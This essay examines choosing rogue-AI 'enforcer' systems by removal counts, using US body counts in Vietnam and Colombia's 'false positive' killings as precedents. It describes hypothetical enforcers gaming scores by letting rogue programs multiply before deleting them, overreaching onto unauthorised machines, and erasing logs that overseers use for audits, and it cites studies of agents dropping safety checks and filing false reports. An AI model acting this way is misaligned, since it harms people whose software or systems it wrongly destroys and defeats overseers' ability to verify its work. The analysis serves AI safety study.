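# Choosing AI Enforcers by Enforcement Counts: The Body-Count Problem

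## What does it mean to choose AI enforcers by their results?

An enforcer AI, or enforcer, is an AI system that finds, blocks or removes rogue AI, meaning other AI systems that act outside the control or permission of the people responsible for them. Researchers have proposed enforcers for emergencies in which a rogue system has spread across many computers, and security companies already sell milder versions for everyday use. Developers will probably build several variants of an enforcer, which differ in training, settings or instructions, then keep, copy or expand some and drop the rest. They need some record on which to base this selection.

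The easiest record to use is an enforcement count, a tally of acts such as removals or flagged threats. The body-count problem is that judging enforcers by this count rewards every act that raises it, including wrongful ones. The name comes from the US Army's practice in Vietnam of measuring progress by the number of enemy dead its units reported.

### What counts as rogue

Definitions of rogue AI vary, and the choice of definition affects what would be counted. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, ties the term to loss-of-control events, in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that developers and users did not intend. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the narrower definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which control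 is lost only when nobody has it and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible.

Some researchers object to the word "rogue." Companies described their agents as having gone rogue after agents run by OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 (Homeland Security News Wire, *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*). *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Vishal Misra, who held that the agents did what their training had taught them and that the barriers around the test were lax.

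Whoever keeps an enforcement count has to decide which definition of "rogue" to use. An agent that breaks out of a test while pursuing its assigned goal is plausibly rogue by Vermeer's definition, but not by the narrower one if its developer can still switch it off. Two enforcers could do identical work and have different monthly totals because their owners chose different definitions.

### Proposals to fight AI with AI

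The argument for enforcers starts from the worry that a rogue system might have no off switch. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that AI could become able to copy itself across the internet by the end of the year if it kept improving at its historical rate. The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* reports that the company ran a small Google model on 15 off-brand Android TV boxes and saw models replicate across a simplified test network. Medium-sized models could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic said such a replicator would have no central point to shut off.

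Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that nobody yet knows how likely the scenario is.

In his paper, Vermeer assumes the worst case, a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe, and asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice. He considers shutting down the global internet, detonating nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground, and using two kinds of AI tool.

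Digital vermin, an idea Vermeer credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would be self-copying programs that colonise computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. They would have to be highly skilled at hacking and able to modify themselves fast enough to keep competing. Ideally they would also have a kill switch, though Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

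Hunter/killer AI would go further by spreading to the machines that the rogue AI occupies and eradicating it there. It would have to beat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control or sharing human aims. Vermeer doubts that anyone can have both, since restrictions that keep the hunter controllable may also make it lose to a rogue AI that has none. He thinks greater computing power might make up for this, because the hunter's owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to rely on hacked devices. He judges the AI tools more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but calls them highly speculative and concludes that prevention matters most.

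Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, agrees that a hunter/killer would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. He would use it later in a crisis, after people have cut off the rogue system's networks and computing, to clear out what remains. He, too, calls the tools hypothetical. His framework does not cover detection or verification, including how to establish that a target really is rogue.

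*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, proposes a gentler approach, a "digital immune system". Nouri wants the government to fund "defensive AI", models trained on large amounts of normal activity as well as known attack patterns. Such a model would flag deviations from normal activity and contain threats before people noticed them. Banks already catch fraudulent payments this way, and Nouri would extend the method to power grids, to laboratories that synthesise DNA and to disinformation.

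Nouri is mostly concerned with people who misuse AI, but the same tools would also work against a rogue system. They would have to handle activity that is unusual but harmless. He asks a coalition of standard-setters, security agencies and companies to test the tools rigorously, but does not say which results should count as good.

Commercial products are more cautious than either proposal. Computer Weekly's *Guardian agents* describes AI systems that watch other AI systems and redirect or block what they do. Apollo Research's Watcher, described in the Russian report *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ* (2026), checks an agent's actions, passes suspicious ones to a stronger model, and then leaves the decision to a person. People also operate most of the shutdown tools in TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, though one can act by itself when an agent's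 security score drops below a set level. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found the same caution across defensive agents and named alert fatigue from false positives as their main recurring failure.

### One round of selection

Suppose a cloud company deploys ten variants of an enforcer, all built on the same model. They differ in their threshold, the level of suspicion at which an enforcer acts. They also differ in what they may do. Some can only quarantine a suspect program, others can delete it, and a few may follow it from the company's machines onto a customer's. After a month, the staff compare how many removals each variant made. They copy the variant with the most removals across the network, retire the lowest-ranked, create a few new variations on the top one, and repeat the process the next month.

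Retraining has a similar effect with a single model. Engineers adjust it toward a higher score, which makes whatever behaviour raised the score more common. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (2025) describes such a cycle for industrial control systems. Researchers had a detector try to spot attacks, retrained it on the cases it got wrong together with saved examples, and repeated this until detection stayed above a preset level. They worked on testbeds, where they could know which events were attacks. A hunter/killer AI on the open internet would have no such record to be checked against.

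Copying is also more thorough with software than with people. An army that promotes a successful officer fills one post, while a company can copy a successful AI variant onto thousands of machines the same day. Each copy has all of the variant's habits, including those nobody examined because the dashboard didn't track them.

### Why removals and flags are the tempting score

Each removal is logged with a time and a target, so anyone can count the removals the same day. But the company wants to prevent attacks, and an attack that never happens leaves no log entry. A quiet month may mean that the enforcer did its job, that there was nothing to catch, or that it missed something nobody else has found yet.

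Detection totals already serve as headline figures. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that its detections of risky behaviour are growing 2.5 times as fast for AI agents as for humans. That number would rise if agents behaved worse, but also if companies ran more agents or installed more sensors. The same article mentions a survey in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could root out rogue agents, while only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga says that stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop and proving afterwards what it did.

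Officials could face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which players acting as senior US security officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and stressed the need to find out quickly who was responsible. An enforcer that deletes its target may also delete the evidence needed to identify the attacker.

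### Hit rate, precision and base rate

An enforcement count mixes together two things that can be measured separately, hit rate and precision. The hit rate is the share of real threats that an enforcer catches. Precision is the share of its flags or removals that were correct, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common real threats are among everything the enforcer examines.

The figures below are invented. Variant A has a high threshold, while Variant B has a low one and wrongly removes one harmless program in every hundred.

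| | Variant A | Variant B | Variant B, rogue programs common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs examined | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Rogue programs (base rate) | 100 (0.1%) | 100 (0.1%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| Rogue programs removed | 80 | 95 | 9,500 |
| Harmless programs removed | 10 | 999 | 900 |
| Enforcement count | 90 | 1,094 | 10,400 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 89% | 8.7% | 91% |

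On the first network, variant B's count is twelve times variant A's. B caught 15 more rogue programs and destroyed 989 more harmless ones. Someone might still prefer B if a single missed rogue program could cause a catastrophe and the harmless programs were easy to restore. But the count doesn't help with that decision, because a variant that removed 1,094 harmless programs and no rogue ones would have the same count as B.

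The last column shows the same variant at the same threshold on a network where rogue programs are a hundred times as common, and there most of its removals are correct. Any base rate for rogue AI on the open internet is currently close to guesswork. Precision and hit rate are better measures than the count, but they are harder to obtain. Measuring precision requires checking removals afterward, and measuring the hit rate requires knowing how many rogue programs the enforcer missed.

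Researchers can avoid this problem in a benchmark because they create the cases themselves. *StepShield* (2026) scores detectors of rogue agents on how early they catch the bad behaviour, using records of rogue activity generated for the benchmark.

### Three ways the count can go wrong

The failure in the table is the false positive, a harmless target that an enforcer flags as a threat. If the enforcer then removes the target, this false removal looks the same as a correct one in a plain tally.

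An enforcer overreaches when it acts against targets, or by means, that its mandate does not cover. The cloud company's variant that follows a suspect onto a customer's machine could have perfect precision, removing only real rogue programs, while breaking into computers it had no authority to enter. This risk is serious in the hunter/killer proposal, which requires the enforcer to be able to establish itself in new systems. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), current systems lack safeguards to limit escalation between interacting agents. Defensive software with wide access can also do great damage by accident. Ortutay recalls a cybersecurity firm's faulty update that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and government offices in 2024.

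Gaming a score means raising it without doing the work it is meant to measure. An enforcer that stops a rogue program at once scores one removal. An enforcer that lets the program copy itself fifty times and then deletes every copy scores at least fifty, and every removal is correct. This can happen without any plan to deceive. If a variant happens to be slow in this way, people who select enforcers by removals will keep it.

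### What nobody has tested

Researchers could settle the matter by running several rogue-hunting variants, choosing among them by removals over multiple rounds, and then auditing the survivors for wrongful removals. No study published up to November 2026 appears to have done this. The case against choosing by count therefore rests on human precedents, arithmetic, and AI systems that resemble enforcers in some respects. The human precedents are an imperfect guide because soldiers and police officers have careers to protect and software does not, and the arithmetic depends on the accuracy of its inputs.

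Researchers have run part of the cycle in several recent papers. *CoDeL* (2026) repeatedly trained a defender against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Over ten rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) compared detectors of simulated influence campaigns by how often a newly trained opponent escaped them. The worst miss rate was 23% for the full method of repeated training and 81% for a detector with static training.

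Repeated rounds can evidently produce stronger defenders, which favours the practice. But both scores measure only attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would do perfectly on either. *Pretext* (2026) also recorded false alarms, and one of the learning detectors in that study had come to hold attacks down by flagging almost everything, including harmless items.

Part of *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers selection among whole agents, rather than retraining a single agent. The threats it lists include competing agents dropping safety checks to improve performance and selection eliminating the safer variants. According to the paper, testing agents one at a time would not reveal this.

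The closest example of a false accusation for gain comes from *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), which gave simulated populations of AI agents a way to report rule-breakers for punishment. Agents fine-tuned to behave badly, on data unrelated to the simulations, filed false reports that eliminated their competitors, even though their instructions told them to follow the rules. However, they gained by removing rivals, and nobody was choosing among them by the number of reports they filed.

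## What happened when the US Army counted bodies in Vietnam?

In Vietnam, the US Army judged units and officers partly by the number of enemy dead they reported. There is good evidence that this corrupted the reports and led to civilian deaths. Historians still disagree about how wrong the overall total was.

### Why enemy dead became the measure

In a conventional war, commanders can follow progress on a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a dissertation on how the Army measured its performance, gives the example of Normandy in 1944, where officers could count the troops ashore, the ground they held and the Germans killed or captured. South Vietnam had no front lines, and holding ground no longer meant much.

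The US government also never allowed large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos. According to *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in Cambridge University Press's history of the war, the military therefore hoped to win largely through attrition, which meant killing communist soldiers faster than the other side could replace them until it gave up. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, had other goals, such as bringing more people into secure areas, but he thought attrition had to come first.

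A strategy of attrition requires an estimate of enemy losses, and Westmoreland's headquarters based its estimate mainly on bodies that troops counted on the battlefield. For every 100 known dead, it assumed that another 28 men (35 by 1967) would die of their wounds or be permanently disabled. Each invented body therefore added 1.28 or 1.35 men to the estimate.

Even an honest count could give a misleading picture of the war. During Operation Attleboro in autumn 1966, American units reported 1,016 casualties in a division of the Vietcong, the communist forces of the South. The division then avoided battle, withdrew towards Cambodia and came back once the Americans had left. Daddis concludes that the operation did not break the Vietcong's political hold on the province.

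### How a number reached headquarters

Captain Michael O'Mera worked in the operations centre of the 25th Infantry Division from April 1969. He marked brigades' reports on maps, briefed the division's commanders and passed the figures up to II Field Force, the headquarters above the division. The *Testimony of Michael O'Mera*, given at hearings chaired by Representative Ronald Dellums in 1971, describes how units raised their figures.

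Some made up a number after an artillery or air strike. Others counted graves, or swept the ground and doubled the number of bodies they found. O'Mera thought the reports based on radar were among the most flagrant. At night, radar would pick up what could have been 20 to 25 people or moving trees. Artillery fired at the spot, and the brigade reported 12 dead, about half the number on the screen. Troops who searched the area the next day found nothing.

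Sometimes the people asking for a body count didn't care whether it was real. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led US forces in the 1991 Gulf War, commanded a battalion in Vietnam. *The War in Numbers* quotes his recollection that when he told callers on the radio he didn't know the body count after a battle, they would tell him to make one up. Eventually he would say 250 to get rid of them.

O'Mera's division also made its ratio of enemy to American dead look better than it was by listing wounded soldiers who died after reaching hospital as "died of wounds" rather than "killed in action". O'Mera worried that the national totals omitted these men, but according to *The War in Numbers*, the official figure for deaths by hostile action included both categories. The national figure for American dead was therefore quite accurate.

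### What a high count brought

*The War in Numbers* reports that officers who failed to produce high body counts harmed their chances of promotion. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, explains that the count mattered so much to them because field officers generally held a command for six or twelve months, too short a time to build up local government or win public support. The body count was the one measure they could reliably raise before their superiors evaluated them.

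Commanders could also lose their posts. One general, quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, wrote that many filed false reports to avoid this. The obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) says Kinnard overheard a senior general talking to a colonel who was in line for promotion. When the colonel said that the Vietcong were getting harder to find, the general replied that brigade commanders were not.

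Some units tied soldiers' rest periods, leave and decorations to the body count, according to an internal 1970 Army report quoted in Turse's *A My Lai a Month* (2008). The report's anonymous author, a Vietnam veteran, thought that soldiers in such units would find it almost impossible to resist killing indiscriminately, or at least reporting every dead Vietnamese as an enemy. According to Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*, junior officers complained in the US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970) of quotas and orders to recount until they had enough.

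A count can distort the work it measures even if every entry is true. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols moved to crowded waters, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from places where they were more likely to meet the enemy.

On land, O'Mera said, commanders sent out patrols every day as bait, hoping the enemy would attack and expose itself to American artillery. O'Mera had observed this from a desk job, and a congressman at the hearing warned the witnesses not to claim more about generals' motives than they could prove. But another witness, Captain Hayward, had been an aide to a general who used troops as bait in 1966. The general let word spread that engineers were coming to repair a bridge, then sent an armoured cavalry squadron down the road instead. The squadron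 took serious casualties, and the division got a large body count.

### What the generals said afterwards

Kinnard, a retired Army brigadier general turned political scientist, surveyed the war's commanders in 1974. He sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity, according to Frank Jones of the US Army War College in *Post-War Truth Telling*. Jones gives the response rate as 64%, while the World of Books description of Kinnard's book gives 67%, so between 110 and 116 generals answered.

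Of these, 61% called the body counts "often inflated", and 55% called another measure, the kill ratio, a misleading way to estimate progress.

Secondary accounts often make the main finding stronger than it was. Wikipedia says that 61% of 173 generals surveyed in 1977 believed the counts were "grossly exaggerated". But 1977 is the year Kinnard published his book, 173 is the number of generals he approached, and the answer the 61% chose was "often inflated". Kinnard may have helped to spread the mistake, since, according to his obituary, he used the stronger phrase when speaking to *The Washington Post*. The difference matters because "often inflated" describes how often units exaggerated but not by how much.

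The finding is still striking because these men had commanded the forces that produced the counts and had some reason to defend them. But a third of the generals didn't reply, and those who did were looking back on a war that was going badly. Most would have known the counts from reports.

### Operation Speedy Express

From December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division fought in the Mekong Delta, a densely populated farming region and a Vietcong stronghold. Its commander for most of that time, Major General Julian Ewell, pressed his units for high body counts. The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 Americans. It captured 2,579 people and only 748 weapons, about one weapon for every 15 enemy dead it claimed.

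Alex Shimkin, who worked for *Newsweek* in Saigon, noticed the shortage of weapons in 1971 and investigated it with the magazine's bureau chief. *Pacification's Deadly Price* (Buckley, 1972) reports that the US command said many guerrillas carried no firearms, and that an officer of the division said soldiers shot guerrillas before they could reach their weapons. Buckley rejected both explanations, arguing that virtually all the Vietcong were well armed.

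The division's own figures are also evidence against the command's case. Major Edwin Deagle analysed them and found that one of the division's ten infantry battalions had captured 40% of the weapons. If the guerrillas were simply short of guns, the battalions should have captured more similar numbers of weapons, unless they were fighting very different opponents.

Some of the difference probably came from whom the soldiers treated as an enemy. A sergeant from the division wrote anonymous letters to senior generals in 1970 and 1971, which Turse later found in the National Archives. The sergeant wrote that units shot anyone who ran, and that helicopters hovered over farmers until they ran. Major William Taylor told Turse about a flight with Colonel Ira Hunt, Ewell's deputy, during which a gunner killed two people in a rice field. Hunt said they were Vietcong because they wore black pajamas,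 which Taylor had thought farm workers wore too.

Hunt denied that pressure for body count had led to mass killing, and said in 2006 that he found it unbelievable that anyone would shoot civilians to raise the count. In a 1974 book for the Army, he and Ewell had also rejected the charge of obsession with body count.

Louis Janowski, an American adviser in the Delta, had flown on helicopter missions and evacuated the wounded. In a 1970 report he estimated that where 8% of the population was Vietcong (the base rate), about 8% of the people killed by support fire were Vietcong. This was only his impression, but if he was right, the gunners did no better than if they had fired at random.

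Nobody counted the dead civilians. Estimates include:

- An American official with long experience in the Delta told Buckley that if 10,899 people had died, at least 5,000 of them were noncombatants. On that estimate, the precision of the count was 54% at best.
- According to Wikipedia, an Army Inspector General estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.
- The National Liberation Front, the Vietcong's political organisation, claimed that the division had killed 3,000 people, mostly women, children and the elderly, by the start of April. It had an interest in a high figure, though its figure was the lowest of the three.

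Hospital records offer firmer evidence, though only for the wounded. The civilian hospital in Ben Tre, which served one small area, treated 1,882 people for war wounds during the operation. American fire had wounded 1,431 of them and the Vietcong 451. In March, when the division claimed a record of more than 3,000 enemy dead, the hospital admitted 343 people with wounds from American fire, compared with a monthly average of about 240 during the operation. The records cannot show whether any soldier knew he was firing at civilians.

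In April 1969 the Army rewarded the division's commander, Ewell, by putting him in charge of II Field Force, then the largest American combat command and the headquarters to which O'Mera was sending his division's counts. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor, called the division's performance "magnificent". After Ewell retired, the Army's chief of staff invited him and Hunt to write up their methods for future use. The cloud company selects its enforcers in much the same way.

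The sergeant's letter prompted the Army's acting general counsel to commission the 1970 report on incentives, which found the sergeant's account credible. But the Army closed its investigation in September 1971, when it had barely begun. Turse found no record that the Army court-martialled anyone from the division for killing civilians during the operation.

### Headquarters had other measures

Daddis thinks the many histories that describe the body count as the Army's only measure of success are too simplistic. Westmoreland's headquarters issued monthly reports on subjects ranging from road security to lost weapons, and Askonas, who relies largely on Daddis's later book, puts the number of measures at more than 180. HistoryNet's *Measuring the Metrics Problem in Vietnam*, a review of that book, mentions 14,000 pounds of reports a day.

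All this information didn't help much, because nobody had decided which figures mattered most. Daddis blames officers' inexperience with this kind of war and the lack of an agreed strategy. A body count was useful when Americans were fighting regular North Vietnamese regiments in the highlands. It was a poor measure of whether a village in the Mekong Delta was escaping Vietcong control, yet Ewell pushed hardest for it there. In an article for History News Network, Daddis adds that commentators could find a statistic to support any verdict on the war.

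In Askonas's account, the worst distortion happened in the field, where officers' careers depended on the counts they reported. He cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He believes the count would have remained valuable if headquarters could have collected it in secret.

That diagnosis also fits the Hamlet Evaluation System, which rated how far the government controlled each village. Controlling villages looked like a better goal than killing, and *The War in Numbers* considers the ratings more realistic than the body count. But officers whose careers benefited from good ratings could influence them, and often did.

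Headquarters was also under such pressure. Attrition depends on how many enemy soldiers remain as well as how many are killed. In 1967 Westmoreland blocked an upward revision of enemy strength because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. His staff then removed categories, including village militias, from the total. When the communists launched the Tet Offensive in January 1968, the official figure for North Vietnamese regulars in the South was 55,744. By July the Army's analysts had raised their estimate for January to 93,501.

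### Was the total wrong?

Units clearly inflated their counts, but they also missed many of the dead. *The War in Numbers* argues that fewer than half of communist soldiers' deaths happened where anyone could have counted them. Troops rarely inspected ground that aircraft or artillery had hit, the enemy carried away bodies, and disease must have killed many more. These uncounted deaths may have equaled or outnumbered the false claims.

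The official figures are compatible with this. The United States claimed to have killed 851,000 communist soldiers from 1965 to 1972, while Vietnam's government has stated losses of 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war. But the Vietnamese figures are so round that they look like guesses, and they cover a longer period. A Wikipedia article cites a lower Vietnamese figure of 849,018 military dead, which includes a third who died outside combat and excludes the missing. On that figure, whether the American total was too high depends heavily on how many of the missing died in battle. The same article reports that US defence officials thought their own total should be cut by 30%.

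Askonas thinks the total was off by no more than 15 or 20%, partly because much of it came from artillery and bombing, which he thinks were assessed more carefully. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *The War in Numbers* that troops could seldom check the places that were shelled or bombed, and with O'Mera's account of the radar reports. The total may still have been about right, but largely by luck.

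A roughly correct total doesn't make the count a fair way to compare units. In the invented example below, the errors cancel out exactly.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Both units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers killed | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Enemy bodies found | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Civilians counted as enemy | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Bodies invented | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Reported count | 40 | 80 | 120 |

Headquarters would have the right total, 120, but would promote the commander of unit B, which killed a fifth as many enemy soldiers as unit A but reported twice as many kills. The same could happen to a company that checks its enforcers' combined removals against an outside estimate of how many rogue programs were on its network. The two numbers could match even if the top-ranked variant was mostly deleting harmless software.

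The Army had figures on captured weapons for each battalion, which might have distinguished the two units, but soldiers could manipulate those figures too. The anonymous sergeant wrote that his unit explained missing weapons by reporting that bullets had destroyed them or that they had fallen into a canal. Others planted weapons. The journalist Deborah Nelson describes Sergeant Roy Bumgarner, who in 1969 killed two teenage duck-herders and an irrigation worker, left weapons around their bodies and reported three dead enemy fighters. Nelson was told that he was taking part in a body-count competition at the time. After angry villagers demanded an investigation, a court martial convicted him, fined him $582 and reduced his rank. Soldiers in Colombia later used the same deception on a far larger scale.

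## What did rewards for kills do in Colombia?

Between 2002 and 2008, Colombian soldiers killed thousands of civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call the victims "false positives". Soldiers had committed such murders before, but the number surged after the government strengthened its rewards for killing guerrillas and collapsed after it withdrew those rewards.

The evidence for Colombia is better than it is for Vietnam, because a special court has spent years identifying the dead and economists have compared places where the rewards should have had a strong effect with places where they should have had a weak one.

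### What the army rewarded

Álvaro Uribe became president in August 2002, after peace talks with the country's largest guerrilla group, the FARC, collapsed. He enlarged the military and gave it stronger incentives to fight. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) dates the period of strong rewards from the beginning of 2003 to the end of 2008.

At first the rewards were informal. Soldiers earned leave, medals, training courses and promotions for combat kills. According to one soldier's account in a 2010 report by the UN investigator Philip Alston, a kill earned 15 days' leave, and soldiers tried to earn it before important holidays. Another soldier described a sergeant who took part in the murders, won a trip to the United States for a human rights course, and resumed killing when he came back.

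In November 2005 the Ministry of Defence issued a secret order, Directive 29, with a list of payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups, seizing weapons and supplying information. The press later obtained it. Four features made it easy to abuse:

- The payments were meant for outside informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some of them collected.
- It allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders. Each low-ranking fighter was worth less, but the number of rewards for them had no limit.
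- Soldiers did not need a superior's approval before the operation that earned the reward.
- They could justify a killing with intelligence produced afterwards.

The directive offered unlimited rewards for killing low-ranking fighters, and those kills were the easiest to fake. Almost any young man's body could pass for a low-ranking fighter's, but soldiers would struggle to pass off a stranger's body as that of a guerrilla leader, whose name and face people know.

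A presidential decree of May 2006 offered bonuses of up to twelve months' salary for operations of "national importance", far more than a fortnight's leave, but the president approved each bonus himself. Acemoglu and colleagues don't think these bonuses led directly to false positives.

Commanders also added pressure. In November 2026 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a court created under the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC, named ten retired generals as most responsible for the spread of the killings. One of them was Mario Montoya, who headed the army from 2006 to 2008. According to Blu Radio's *Imputan al general (r) Mario Montoya y otros 9 generales*, the court found that he had promoted numerical targets, unit rankings and incentives that favoured reported deaths over other results. Montoya told the court that he had never encouraged crimes and his subordinates had deceived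 him. The judges concluded that he had known of the allegations early and kept up the pressure anyway. He has refused to accept responsibility, so his case now goes to the court's prosecutors.

Colombia's Attorney General's Office has also argued that commanders valued kills more than captures. That preference helped hide the fraud, because a captured civilian could have told a judge that he was a farmer.

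### How soldiers staged a combat death

Caracol Radio's *Mario Montoya y otros dos generales en retiro no aceptaron responsabilidad* (2026) summarises the methods the JEP identified. Soldiers killed people accused of helping the guerrillas, people they had lured with false job offers, and people who were already wounded or defenceless. They planted weapons on the bodies, including weapons they had seized in earlier operations and not recorded.

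The staging was often careless. Photographs in the magazine *Semana* showed one victim with his boots on the wrong feet and another with grenades in his pockets, where they could easily have exploded in a real fight. Soldiers also put victims' fingers on the triggers of guns that had never been fired, according to forensic tests.

Such crude work could succeed because killings were rarely punished. Alston cited estimates that up to 98.5% of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished.

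The rewards made kill counts a misleading way to choose which units to copy. Lieutenant Colonel Germán León Durán commanded an infantry battalion from December 2005 to November 2006, and it became known as the battalion with the most kills in its brigade. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP condena al coronel retirado Germán León Durán por «falsos positivos»* (2026) reports the court's finding that 94.8% of the results the battalion claimed in that period were illegitimate, which gives a precision of about 5%.

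### More victims as the war receded

The estimated number of victims has risen as investigators have gathered more records. In 2021 the JEP counted at least 6,400 for 2002 to 2008, while prosecutors had acknowledged 2,249 until 2020 (Taipei Times, 2021). *Colombia's JEP increases number of 'false positive' killings to 7,837* (Dorado Suaza, 2026) reports a revised count of 7,837 for 1990 to 2016, and by November 2026 that count was 7,961. The court has established the time, place and manner of death for 2,702 people killed between 2002 and 2008.

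Acemoglu and colleagues used older and more cautious data from CINEP, a Jesuit research organisation that had collected reports of killings from newspapers, the clergy and other local sources. CINEP had recorded 1,513 false-positive victims between 1988 and 2011. The economists matched these with data on real guerrillas and paramilitaries killed by the government in 893 municipalities. The table gives averages per municipality per year.

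| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 (strong rewards) | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed and reported as fighters | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Real fighters killed | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |
| Guerrilla attacks | 0.957 | 0.325 | 0.220 |
| Share of brigades led by colonels | 11% | 22% | 44% |

False positives rose about ninefold, while deaths of real fighters fell by almost a third. An air raid that killed 260 people at a FARC camp in September 2002 inflates the earlier figure for fighters, but without it the fall is still about a quarter. On these numbers, the share of those killed who were real fighters dropped from 98% to 81%. The true share was probably lower, because CINEP recorded only about a fifth as many victims as the JEP has since documented.

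The Ministry of Defence's statistics showed the number of guerrillas killed rising through most of these years. Acemoglu and colleagues give a reason to distrust these statistics, which imply that the government killed, captured or demobilised more than 50,000 guerrillas from 2002 to 2007, when estimates put the guerrillas' strength at about 15,000.

In El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos*, JEP president Danilo Rojas Betancourth said that the number of false-positive victims had increased as guerrilla and paramilitary activity declined, and that in 2007 there were more than eight such victims for every person killed in the FARC's military actions.

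This is what one would expect if commanders kept demanding kills as real fighters became harder to find. The guerrillas were withdrawing to more remote areas, but units were still ranked by their kill counts. An enforcer AI that had cleared most of the rogue programs from a network would face the same problem the following month.

### A model of the officer's choice

Acemoglu and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which an officer divides his effort between two tasks. Good effort, a_T, goes into fighting guerrillas, and bad effort, a_F, goes into killing civilians and disguising them. Leaving out the random element, these efforts produce true positives, q_T, and false positives, q_F:

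q_T = a_T

q_F = χa_T + a_F

The symbol χ stands for collateral damage, meaning civilians who die by accident when soldiers go after real guerrillas. (In the full model, the number of kills grows exponentially with q_T and q_F, which doesn't change the direction of the results.)

Headquarters cannot see the two kinds of kill separately. It sees only a score:

score = q_T + αq_F

Here α is the share of false kills that the record counts as successes, which can be called the miscredit rate. Good local courts lower it. If α is 1, an officer gets as much credit for a murdered farmer as for a guerrilla, and if α is 0, investigators expose every false kill and the officer gets no credit for any of them.

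The officer receives a fixed salary plus πs times his score, where s is the strength of the rewards and π is how much he cares about them, for instance because he wants a promotion. An extra unit of good effort therefore earns him πs(1 + αχ), and an extra unit of bad effort earns him πsα. Effort also costs him something, and each further unit costs more than the last. In the simplest case, where effort on one task doesn't make the other harder, he chooses:

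a_T = πs(1 + αχ) / c_T

a_F = πsα / c_F

The terms c_T and c_F set how costly each kind of effort is. Since s appears in both equations, doubling the strength of rewards doubles both kinds of effort. Headquarters can't use rewards to increase real fighting without also increasing murder, unless α is zero. Even then, accidental deaths increase with the fighting.

The example below uses invented values, with χ at 0.1 and both costs at 1.

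| | Weak courts (α = 0.8) | Weak courts, rewards doubled | Strong courts (α = 0.1), rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good effort | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.02 |
| Bad effort | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| False positives | 0.91 | 1.82 | 0.40 |
| Score seen by headquarters | 1.81 | 3.61 | 2.06 |

When rewards are doubled, strong courts cut false positives by 78% and good effort by only 6%. But the score falls by 43%, so a general who looked only at the score might conclude that the judges were badly hurting the war effort.

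Weak courts can also reduce real fighting. If staging a kill takes time that soldiers would have spent on patrol, a higher α draws effort away from fighting the guerrillas.

The officer has his own reason to want weak courts. If we ignore risk, a small increase in α is worth πs·q_F to him, because each false kill he already produces earns a little more credit. Stronger rewards raise both the value of that credit and the number of false kills, so doubling s quadruples this gain. An officer who dislikes risk enough might prefer to leave the courts alone, since a higher α also makes his pay less predictable. Otherwise, the rewards give him a motive to corrupt investigators or frighten witnesses if he has the power to do so.

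An enforcer AI could raise its own miscredit rate by erasing the logs staff need to check its removals, whether or not it intends to cheat.

### Colonels, generals and judges

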